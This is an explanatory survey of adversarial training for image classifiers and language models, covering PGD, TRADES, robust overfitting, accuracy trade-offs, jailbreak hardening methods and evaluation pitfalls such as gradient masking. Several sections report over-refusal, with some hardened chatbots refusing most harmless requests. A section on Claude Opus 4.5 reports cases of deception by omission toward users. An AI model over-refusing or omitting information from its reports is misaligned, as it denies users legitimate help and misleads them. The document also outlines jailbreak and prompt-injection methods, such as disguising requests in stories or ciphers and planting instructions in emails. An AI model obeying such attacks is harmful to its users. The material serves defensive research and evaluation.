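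"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD comes near the true maximum loss by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. This is decent evidence that another gradient-based attack wouldn't find a much higher loss, though it doesn't rule out rare, isolated changes that do more damage.

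The quality of the search matters a great deal in training. When the limit on perturbation size was large, networks trained on the one-step attack learned to handle the narrow range of examples it produces but had no robustness against PGD. The network trained on PGD correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

### The TRADES loss

The min-max objective has no separate term for unaltered inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the original input wrong already, or it may get it right but sit so close to the boundary between two labels that an allowed change pushes it across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

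loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output on the original input and x′ is an altered version within the allowed range. The first term favors accuracy on clean inputs. The second favors stability, since it compares the two outputs with each other rather than with the correct label. The weight β, which the paper writes as 1/λ, sets the balance between them.

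The procedure resembles ordinary PGD training, but the inner search looks for the x′ whose output differs most from f(x). This difference is at its minimum at x, where the gradient is zero, so a search starting there would never move. The developer therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise to x first. She then takes the gradient steps, projecting after each one, and updates the weights on the sum of both terms. The stability term needs no label, so she can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

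Zhang and colleagues varied the weight β on CIFAR-10. Increasing it from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Increasing it further to 5 raised robust accuracy by only another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5 more. With a larger network and β set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the earlier PGD-trained network under the same attack.

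All these figures come from tests on small images with the attacks of their time, so they don't show how robust image models are in 2026. An image model trained on web-scale data needs to be tested separately, under current attacks.

### What changes when the input is text

A word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a small amount, so the gradient may point in a damaging direction where no word exists. Developers have found three ways around this problem.

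The simplest method is to train on attacks that people or programs have already produced. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, paired about 100 plainly worded harmful requests with disguised versions that had worked on the undefended model. In one variant, they trained the model to answer the disguised request as the original model had answered the plain one. In the other, they trained it to have the same internal activations on both requests at the last few positions before the reply begins. The second variant takes less compute for a model that reasons at length, because the training doesn't need to cover thousands of words of reasoning. Both variants depend on the model already refusing the plain request, since they can only carry its existing behaviour over to the disguised one.

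Another approach, latent adversarial training, leaves the text alone and changes the activations, which are ordinary numbers and so allow small steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as:

min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

In this formula, f is the part of the model that turns the prompt x into activations, g is the rest of the model, y is a harmless reply and ỹ is a harmful one. The inner search looks for a disturbance δ that makes the harmful reply likely and the harmless one unlikely, and the weight update has the opposite effect. The implementation disturbs the activations at four depths in the network, keeps the overall size of δ below 6.0, and runs 16 steps of projected gradient descent for each search.

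*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues for this approach because generating attack prompts takes a lot of resources and never covers every attack. It proposes a version meant to cover a broader range of bad behaviour. *Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same alternation without changing the model's weights. Its inner step searches for disturbances that turn a refusal into compliance and that a small separate network cannot easily correct. Its outer step trains that network to push the activations back towards refusal while leaving activations on ordinary requests nearly unchanged.

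In all such methods, δ need not correspond to anything an attacker could type, so some of the training may defend against impossible inputs. A real jailbreak may also disturb the activations by more than the limit allows.

The remaining approach is to train a second model to write the attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that score well. The attacker is rewarded for getting harmful replies and the defender for avoiding them, so any improvement in one changes what works for the other. When only the defender was trained, it soon gave almost no harmful replies to the attacks it saw, but this did not carry over to outside benchmarks.

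### One training loop in detail

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training procedure in enough detail to follow. The procedure makes a guardrail more robust. A guardrail is a separate model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before a chatbot sees it. The attacker is a language model with fixed weights and a list of ways to disguise a request. The system adds new disguises to the list after testing them on another model, and records which ones work best in which order.

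Training starts from an existing guardrail with about eight billion weights and runs for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, the system draws harmful and harmless prompts from public collections. The attacker then disguises each prompt, with up to 20 attempts to make the current guardrail mislabel it. The system keeps the first disguised version that succeeds or, if none does, the last one.

Each disguised prompt then keeps the label of the prompt it came from, so a harmful request is still labelled "unsafe" even if it now looks innocent. The guardrail's own judgement would be useless for labelling, since many of these prompts are in the set because the guardrail got them wrong. The inherited label is right only if the disguise hasn't changed the request, so another language model compares the two versions and drops any pair in which the task or its proper label has changed.

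The guardrail then trains for one pass on 500 examples, half of them disguised prompts and half their plain originals. Each half contains 225 harmless prompts and 25 harmful ones. The updated guardrail becomes the target for the next round. Over the whole run, training uses 10,000 examples, which is a small number for a language model.

### Choosing the settings

The set of allowed changes should be wide enough to cover realistic attacks, because robustness can end abruptly outside it. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their classifier of handwritten digits with changes slightly larger than those used in training, its accuracy dropped sharply. But the changes must also leave the right answer unchanged. An attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, and training a classifier to give that square the photograph's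 original label is pointless. For text, the check for preserved meaning serves the same purpose as a limit on pixel changes. In the self-play experiments, an attacker trained against a fixed defender kept its success rate high partly by writing rewrites that drifted from the original request. Without a check, these rewrites would have entered the training data with the wrong labels.

A stronger attack comes closer to the true inner maximum, and training against a weak one can fail, as one-step training did. However, each extra step requires another gradient computation, and a small network may fail to learn against a strong attack. Some of the smallest networks that Mądry's group trained against PGD put every picture in the same category. The attack in the final evaluation should be stronger than the one in training. The group's CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% under the seven-step attack used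 in its training, over four points higher than under a 20-step attack.

The less ordinary data the training includes, the better a model can do by treating everything unusual as an attack. Ninety per cent of the guardrail's training examples are harmless. The finished guardrail let through 80% of a set of harmless questions about sensitive subjects. When Qi and colleagues left the harmless training prompts undisguised, the figure fell to 59%, presumably because the guardrail had learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. When they removed the harmless prompts altogether, it fell to 25%. Both changes raised the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail caught, so a developer who looked only at that number would have preferred the worse guardrails.

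A fixed set of attacks is cheaper than a renewed one. A developer can inspect it by hand and verify its labels once, and other people can repeat the training exactly. The case for renewal is that a model soon handles the examples it has seen, after which they have little left to teach it. Qi and colleagues compared the options with equal budgets and equal numbers of examples, measuring the average share of harmful prompts caught on nine benchmarks:

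| How the developer supplies the attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts, written once by the strongest attacker | 89.6% |
| New prompts each round, from a fixed list of 100 disguises | 90.3% |
| New prompts each round, from a list that grows without feedback from the guardrail | 91.7% |
| New prompts each round, from a fixed list of 200 disguises | 92.5% |
| New prompts each round, from a list that grows with feedback from the guardrail | 95.0% |

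In this comparison, renewing the list helped mainly when the attacker adapted to the current guardrail. A list that grew without this adaptation did slightly worse than a fixed list of 200. The paper reports only one random seed for training, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

### Robust overfitting and when to stop

In ordinary training, training a large network for longer than necessary usually does little harm. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the error on attacked test pictures rises even as the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting.

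On CIFAR-10, they repeated the PGD training described above and tracked the robust error, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy. It reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after they first reduced the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The extra training made the network less robust, even though its results on the training data improved throughout. On ImageNet, where they continued training publicly released models, the robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They found the same pattern on two other image datasets, with a different measure of the size of a change to an image, and with TRADES.

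Larger networks had lower robust error overall but still got worse with prolonged training. Penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images helped somewhat, but none alone did better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with many extra images labelled by another classifier was the only clear improvement, lowering robust error to 40.2%.

Most of TRADES's apparently large improvement over plain PGD training came from stopping early, which limits robust overfitting. Its reported robust error of 43.4% came from a version saved well before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. When they stopped plain PGD training early, on the same type of network and under the same attack, its robust error was 42.3%.

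A developer who uses the test set to decide when to stop training is using it to select a model, so it is no longer held out. To avoid this, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures as a validation set, attacked them throughout training and selected the saved version of the model with the lowest robust error on them. That version's robust error on the test set was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set itself. (Both figures are higher than 43.2% because the network was smaller.) Selecting with the test set would have made the result look only 0.2 points better in this case, but a developer can't know that without a validation set to compare with.

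A developer can also fix the length of training in advance, as with the guardrail's 20 rounds. The developer then doesn't have to choose among saved versions, but has no protection against training for too long.

A chatbot's developer should choose validation attacks as carefully as test attacks. Suppose she trains on requests hidden in stories. If she stops training when requests in cipher succeed least often, she can't use ciphers for the final test. If she uses new stories to decide when to stop, she may train too long, because resistance to stories may keep improving after resistance to other attacks has begun to fall. If she has enough attack families, she should leave two out of training and use one to decide when to stop and the other for the final test.

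## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, while a comparable network with ordinary training gets about 95%. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable or whether more data and better methods would remove it. Adversarial training can also harm language models in ways that accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't measure, such as making them refuse more harmless questions.

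### A problem no classifier can fully solve

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, however much data it trains on. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other n features is only weakly correlated with y, because it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

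When p = 0.95, n = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is 0.03 on the correct side of zero. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. This is more accurate than using x₁ alone, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

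Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. He can't reverse x₁, because its two values are 2 apart. But he can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 on a positive example, which makes them look exactly as they would if the label were negative. Their average then predicts the wrong label more than 99% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − e, then against this attacker:

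robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p)

The bound comes from the cases in which x₁ and the weak features disagree. With no attacker, they disagree on 5% of examples, nearly always because x₁ is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of examples, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, so they disagree with x₁ on the 95% of examples where x₁ is right. These disagreements look the same as the earlier ones, so the classifier again follows x₁ in at most a fifth of them, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%.

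| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier in the last row uses only x₁, which the attacker can't reverse. Its clean accuracy is 4 points lower than the first row's, but its robust accuracy is 76 points higher. So the loss of clean accuracy can be worth accepting even where the trade-off is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both.

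Real pictures show a similar pattern. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Training against pixel changes of up to 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps reduced this clean accuracy to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6%. Mixing unaltered pictures into the 8-step training raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

### Whether real images have this problem

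The bound applies to photographs only if their classes overlap as the constructed ones do. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between pictures of different classes in four image datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes are about 54 brightness steps apart. The usual attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8 steps, so he could make two pictures identical only if they were within 16 steps of each other. Classes in the other three datasets were also far enough apart to prevent this, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

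If all pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. A picture that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that chooses the nearest class is always right. This argument does not apply to Tsipras's example because normal distributions have no outer limit, and examples of the two classes can be arbitrarily close together.

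However, building this classifier requires every picture in each class, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular datasets, not every picture a camera might produce. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from every other class but even farther from the known examples of its own, in which case comparing it with the nearest training picture gives the wrong answer. So the theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it.

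Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to current training methods. Their PGD-trained network classified 99.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of the test pictures, so it had learned a great deal that didn't carry over to new pictures. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout added about 1 point of clean accuracy and 2 points of robust accuracy, but the network was still about 7 points less accurate on clean pictures than an ordinarily trained one. The house-number result is good evidence that part of the loss is avoidable, though they measured robustness with a fairly weak ten-step attack.

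### When correct examples make a model worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, trace part of the loss in accuracy to a shortage of data. Their explanation covers cases in which a perfectly accurate and robust model exists and every altered example has the right label. They use a small linear model to show how adversarial training can, surprisingly, do harm even in these cases.

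Suppose the right answer is always a × u + b × v, where u and v are two inputs, and the true weights are a = 1 and b = 0. A learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit its data will, with no relevant data, choose a = 0 and b = 0. Training it on one correct example, with u = 1, v = 1 and the answer 1, changes the weights to a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. This improves the estimate of a but worsens the estimate of b, which happened to be right. If v varies much more than u among ordinary inputs, the new error in b outweighs the improvement in a. For example, if u and v both average zero and have variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A second correct example with different proportions of u and v would determine both weights exactly and bring the error to zero.

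Adversarial training makes a network fit many variations around each training picture, and a network with too few pictures may fit them in a way that distorts its answers on other pictures. If so, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when data were very scarce, and that the loss appeared only as they added more. The two findings may be compatible, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the gap in clean accuracy first widens and then closes as data are added.

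Labelled pictures are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, a method that also uses unlabelled pictures. A developer first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to label a large collection of new pictures, then trains a second classifier adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled pictures. The new labels keep the second classifier close to the first one's accurate answers, while adversarial training makes those answers stable. With PGD training, adding 500,000 pictures raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%.

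The extra pictures would have helped an ordinary classifier too. Ordinary self-training on them reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the fair estimate of the remaining loss of clean accuracy is 4.6 points, down from 7.9. The loss also depends on the threat model. When the attacker could rotate and shift pictures instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%.

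Even training on pictures of unrelated things can help. In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) added pictures from outside the ten CIFAR-10 categories and trained the network to give every category equal probability on them, to stop it relying on faint patterns that occur in many kinds of pictures and that attackers exploit. Clean and robust accuracy both rose by almost 2 points with TRADES. With PGD training, robust accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell by about 1 point, so the method doesn't reliably remove the trade-off.

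### More data and larger networks

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated how far a developer can get by enlarging everything. They trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 pictures that image generators had produced, varying the size of the network and the number and quality of the pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results. For perfectly realistic synthetic pictures, it is:

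loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training pictures.

Their best network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic, and reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is usually harder to withstand than PGD alone. The table compares this network with the earlier CIFAR-10 results. In every row the attacker may shift pixels by about 8 brightness steps.

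| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% | 20-step gradient attack |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 20-step gradient attack |
| PGD with 500,000 unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% | 20-step gradient attack |
| TRADES with 500,000 unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% | 20-step gradient attack |
| TRADES | 85.2% | 52.8% | AutoAttack |
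| TRADES with pictures of unrelated things | 86.8% | 54.6% | AutoAttack |
| TRADES with 500 million samples, mostly synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |

More data and greater scale have improved clean and robust accuracy at the same time, which a fixed trade-off would not allow. A considerable gap remains, because the best ordinary classifiers now get nearly 100% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right.

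Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Developers can save some computation by balancing network size against the amount of training data. For instance, halving a network from its most efficient size and training it on more data increases the training computation by only about 10%, and the smaller network takes less computation to run afterwards.

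To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. GPT-4, a language model that can read images, also labelled them. They judged that 727 of the pictures no longer showed what the label claimed. Some had become unrecognisable, and others now clearly showed something else, such as a different animal. If people labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, they would average about 90% on the full test. Removing the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The panel was small and its members had a stake in the result, but their estimate agrees closely with the limit that the formula predicts.

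This result weakens one argument against an inherent trade-off. Raghunathan and colleagues reason that people classify pictures accurately and ignore tiny changes, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. At 8 brightness steps on small pictures, some of the changes evidently fool people. A nearest-class classifier could still return the original label, but that label would contradict what everyone sees in the changed picture. For most pictures, however, people do far better than the networks, so unclear pictures can't account for most of the gap.

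Later comparisons suggest that the loss of clean accuracy persists. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust image models have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, even with the same architecture. On ImageNet, with attacks limited to 4 brightness steps per pixel, the robust models' clean accuracy ranges from 50% to 84% and their robust accuracy from 26% to 64%. MeanSparse Swin-L, one of the strongest, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy, while the ordinary reference model has 93.6% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, some robust models match the ordinary reference model's clean accuracy when the limit applies to the total size of the change instead of to each pixel.

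Language models may gain less robustness from scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which larger language models were more accurate but not consistently more robust.

### How many attacks justify the loss

Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car sees far more ordinary street signs than altered ones, so its designer may prefer an accurate classifier to a robust one. To estimate roughly when that would be right, suppose a share q of inputs are attacks. In the first two rows of the table, the ordinary network is 7.9 points more accurate on unattacked inputs and 45 points less accurate on attacked ones. The two networks make equally many mistakes when 7.9 × (1 − q) = 45 × q, or q = 15%, and few systems face that many attacks.

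But mistakes under attack can do much more damage than ordinary ones. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls to about 0.2%. A developer should therefore estimate how often attacks will happen and how much damage they will do before deciding how much clean accuracy to give up. The developer should also check clean accuracy within each category, because a network can lose most of its accuracy on a rare category while the average hardly changes.

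### Refusals and lost ability in language models

A developer can make a chatbot look robust by making it refuse more, but the chatbot then also refuses requests it should answer. This is called over-refusal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of hardening language models in *HARC*, measuring successful jailbreaks, over-refusal and general ability for each. Their own method, HARC, is one of the recent methods with little reported over-refusal.

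HARC works on a model's internal activations. Earlier research had found one activation pattern that signals a harmful request and another that signals an upcoming refusal. Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one or both while the model reads the request. A persona jailbreak, for example, suppressed only the refusal signal. They also found that the harm signal often returned after the model had begun its harmful answer, too late to stop it.

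HARC therefore trains the model so that harmful requests activate both patterns, during reading and during writing, and harmless requests activate neither. Another term in the loss keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. The training uses plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreaks, so HARC is not strictly adversarial training. The comparison still shows how much the side effects of hardening can vary. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. XSTest and CoCoNot are sets of requests that test for over-refusal.

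| Training method | Successful jailbreaks | Refused on XSTest | Refused on CoCoNot | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% | 66.8 |
| Examples of refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% | 64.7 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 6.7% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 64.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 5.4% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 80.5% | 55.1 |
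| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 67.0 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 19.5% | 66.0 |

RepBend stopped slightly more jailbreaks than HARC, but it refused most harmless requests. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its activations when they resemble harmful content, avoided over-refusal on this model, as HARC did. On another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, Circuit Breakers still refused few harmless requests but stopped far fewer jailbreaks, lowering their success rate only from 63.2% to 50.9%. HARC lowered it to 13.3% and refused fewer harmless requests than the original model.

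Even so, HARC has not removed the trade-off. Adding DPO brought successful jailbreaks on Llama close to zero, and Chua and colleagues describe the combination as preserving the original refusal behaviour, but the refusal rate on CoCoNot rose from 7.4% to 19.5%. HARC alone did little against jailbreaks that disguise a request as a programming task, reducing their success rate from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC, but they found that anyone with access to the weights could undo it by training on about 160 harmful examples.

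A knowledge test alone can miss the damage that training does to a model's other abilities. After RepBend training, the Qwen model refused every harmless request in both sets, and its score on a test of following detailed instructions fell from 53.6% to 0.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 76.3%, almost the same as before.

### Omissions by Claude Opus 4.5

Hardening can also change behaviour that tests of attacks and refusals do not cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a language model released that November, describes two isolated cases of what it calls deception by omission. The model left out worrying information about Anthropic in one case, and worrying instructions in the other, after a failure in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its task.

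Training against prompt injection may have caused both. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. Developers train the model to ignore the planted text and carry on with the user's task. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's email that contains the line "Send all future payments to this new account." The model should not send any money, but it should tell the user about the line. If the training checks only whether the model obeyed, a summary that omits the line scores as well as one that reports it. The model could then learn to pass over suspicious or distracting material in general, including things the user needs to know.

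Two cases are too few to establish the cause. One could check directly by training two copies of the model, one with the prompt-injection examples and one without, and counting the omissions in each. These two cases also have to be weighed against the rest of the assessment, in which Anthropic found low rates of bad behaviour overall and considered Opus 4.5 its best-aligned frontier model yet.

The omissions appeared in the alignment evaluations, which are separate from the prompt-injection tests. The prompt-injection tests included adaptive attackers in programming, computer use and web browsing, but an attack success rate can't show whether the model has started omitting information from its responses to the user.

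### Measuring the costs before accepting a model

To measure what a model has lost through the hardening itself, a developer needs a control model, which is the same starting model given the same amount of further training on the same ordinary data, but without the attacks. Comparing the hardened model only with the original would mix the effect of the attacks with that of the extra data and training, as the results with unlabelled pictures illustrate. If a full control is too expensive, she can make the comparison on a smaller model, though the losses may differ at full size.

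For an image model, an evaluator should run the adversarially trained model and the control on the same unaltered pictures and count those that only one of them gets right. If the adversarially trained model gets 400 pictures wrong that the control got right, and 100 right that the control got wrong, the net loss is 300, but users will notice the 400 new errors. The evaluator should do this for every category that matters and also record the compute used.

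For a chatbot, she needs at least two sets of harmless requests. One should be a sample of what users actually ask, which shows how often the chatbot will over-refuse in practice. The other should contain harmless requests that resemble the training attacks. If she trained on harmful requests hidden in stories, this set should include harmless requests hidden in stories. Qi and colleagues' guardrail became much more likely to flag harmless questions when its harmless training examples were not disguised.

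Small increases in refusals are easy to miss. If the true refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%, a test with 1,000 requests per model measures that 1-point difference with a standard error of about 0.7 points. With 5,000 requests per model, the standard error is about 0.3 points. Evaluators should also read a sample of the answers, because a reply can avoid the question without explicitly refusing.

Tests of ability should require the model to write, follow instructions and complete tasks, as well as answer multiple-choice questions. Side effects are harder to anticipate, but the developer can test the legitimate behaviour that most resembles each behaviour she trains against. After training against prompt injection, for example, she could plant instructions in documents and record separately whether the model obeys them and whether it mentions them to the user. She should also repeat the general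 alignment tests and try other kinds of attack, since hardening a model against one attack can weaken it against another.

Tests that measure the costs of adversarial training also need to be kept out of the training data. Chua and colleagues checked this for their test prompts, and developers should check it for every cost they measure.

She should set the largest acceptable loss on each measure before seeing any results. Otherwise, an impressive fall in attack success will make almost any loss look tolerable. If a model exceeds a limit, she can add ordinary data or defend against a narrower range of attacks. She can also leave the chatbot unchanged and harden a separate guardrail. The guardrail may still block harmless requests, but the chatbot will answer the requests that get through as it did before.

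## Testing a hardened model against attacks it was not trained on

What a developer can learn from attacking a hardened model depends on how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks and whether the attacker could study the finished model.

### Four levels of novelty

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons that users hide inside short stories. She can test it with attacks at four levels of novelty:

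| Test | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a trained attack | New stories around the same weapon requests | The chatbot learned more than the wording of the training prompts |
| New target for a trained attack | Stories that hide requests for help with fraud | Its resistance to story framing extends to other subjects |
| New attack family | Weapon requests in cipher | Its training also helps against a disguise that it never met |
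| Adaptive attack on the finished model | An attacker who tries prompts on this chatbot and revises the ones that fail | This attacker could not break it with the knowledge, attempts and computing power allowed |

A model's resistance to an attack is little evidence that training made it more robust unless the same attack worked before training. A chatbot that can't decode a cipher won't answer a request written in it, and its developer could mistake that for robustness. Developers should therefore run every test on the original model too.

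An adaptive attack can belong to a familiar family. The attacker may use another story, for example, but tune it against this particular chatbot. A model that resists a fixed set of ciphers can therefore still fail against a well-chosen story.

### Gradient masking

An image classifier can also pass a test because the attack malfunctioned. Projected gradient descent (PGD), for example, needs a usable gradient. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a classifier's output scores by 10,000. The order of the scores doesn't change, so every picture keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. But the gaps between scores are now so large that the computer rounds the probability of the top label to exactly 1. On a correctly labelled picture, the loss and its gradient are then zero, so PGD can't determine how to change the picture. Measured robust accuracy rises sharply, although the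 classifier is as easy to fool as before.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several causes of gradient masking, including operations that have no correct gradient and random changes to the input that make the gradient vary between runs. Developers can cause it unintentionally. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. The defence it evaluated processed each picture with some randomness, and a plot of the loss around a picture showed many spikes where a gradient search would get stuck. Holding the randomness fixed made the loss surface much smoother. Two existing checks, including this plot, would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable.

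Another check is to compare attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. Gradient-based attacks should do better because they have more information, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists this as a sign of healthy gradients. If they do worse, the gradients are probably misleading. However, a classifier can show none of the usual warning signs and still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) built a counterexample to a popular list of five signs, which many researchers had treated as a sufficient test.

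Weak attacks were a wider problem because each research team chose its own attack and settings. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four attacks that the evaluator does not have to tune. It counts a picture as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. One of the attacks uses no gradients, so it can expose some cases of masking. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, then applied AutoAttack to many models with the same pictures and limits on the attacker. Its rules exclude randomised classifiers and those with mostly zero gradients, because AutoAttack can overestimate their robustness.

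These standards made results comparable and exposed many weak evaluations. But AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so it can't replace an attack designed for a particular one. RobustBench mostly tests models under the same limits that developers used in training. A high rank is therefore good evidence that a model resists new instances of a familiar attack, but much weaker evidence that it resists other kinds of change to a picture.

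### Distortions that the developer did not foresee

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far robustness to one kind of change carries over to others in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 image classifiers against eight attacks, using 100 categories of ImageNet pictures. Three of the attacks limit the size of the change in different ways. L∞ limits the change to any single pixel value, L2 limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it can alter a few pixels a great deal. The other five warp the picture, alter its compressed JPEG form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise.

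The attacker optimises each distortion to make the classifier err. For snow, this means adjusting the brightness and direction of the flakes. Optimised light snow caused more errors than random heavy snow, so a test with ordinary bad weather would not have revealed the weakness.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, which makes raw accuracies difficult to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy of models that trained on the attack in question. Their score for an attack A is called UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness:

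UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Here ε₁ to ε₆ are six strengths of the attack, and Acc is the tested model's accuracy at each strength. ATA is the best accuracy that a standard network achieved at that strength after adversarial training against A. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one whose developer knew the attack in advance.

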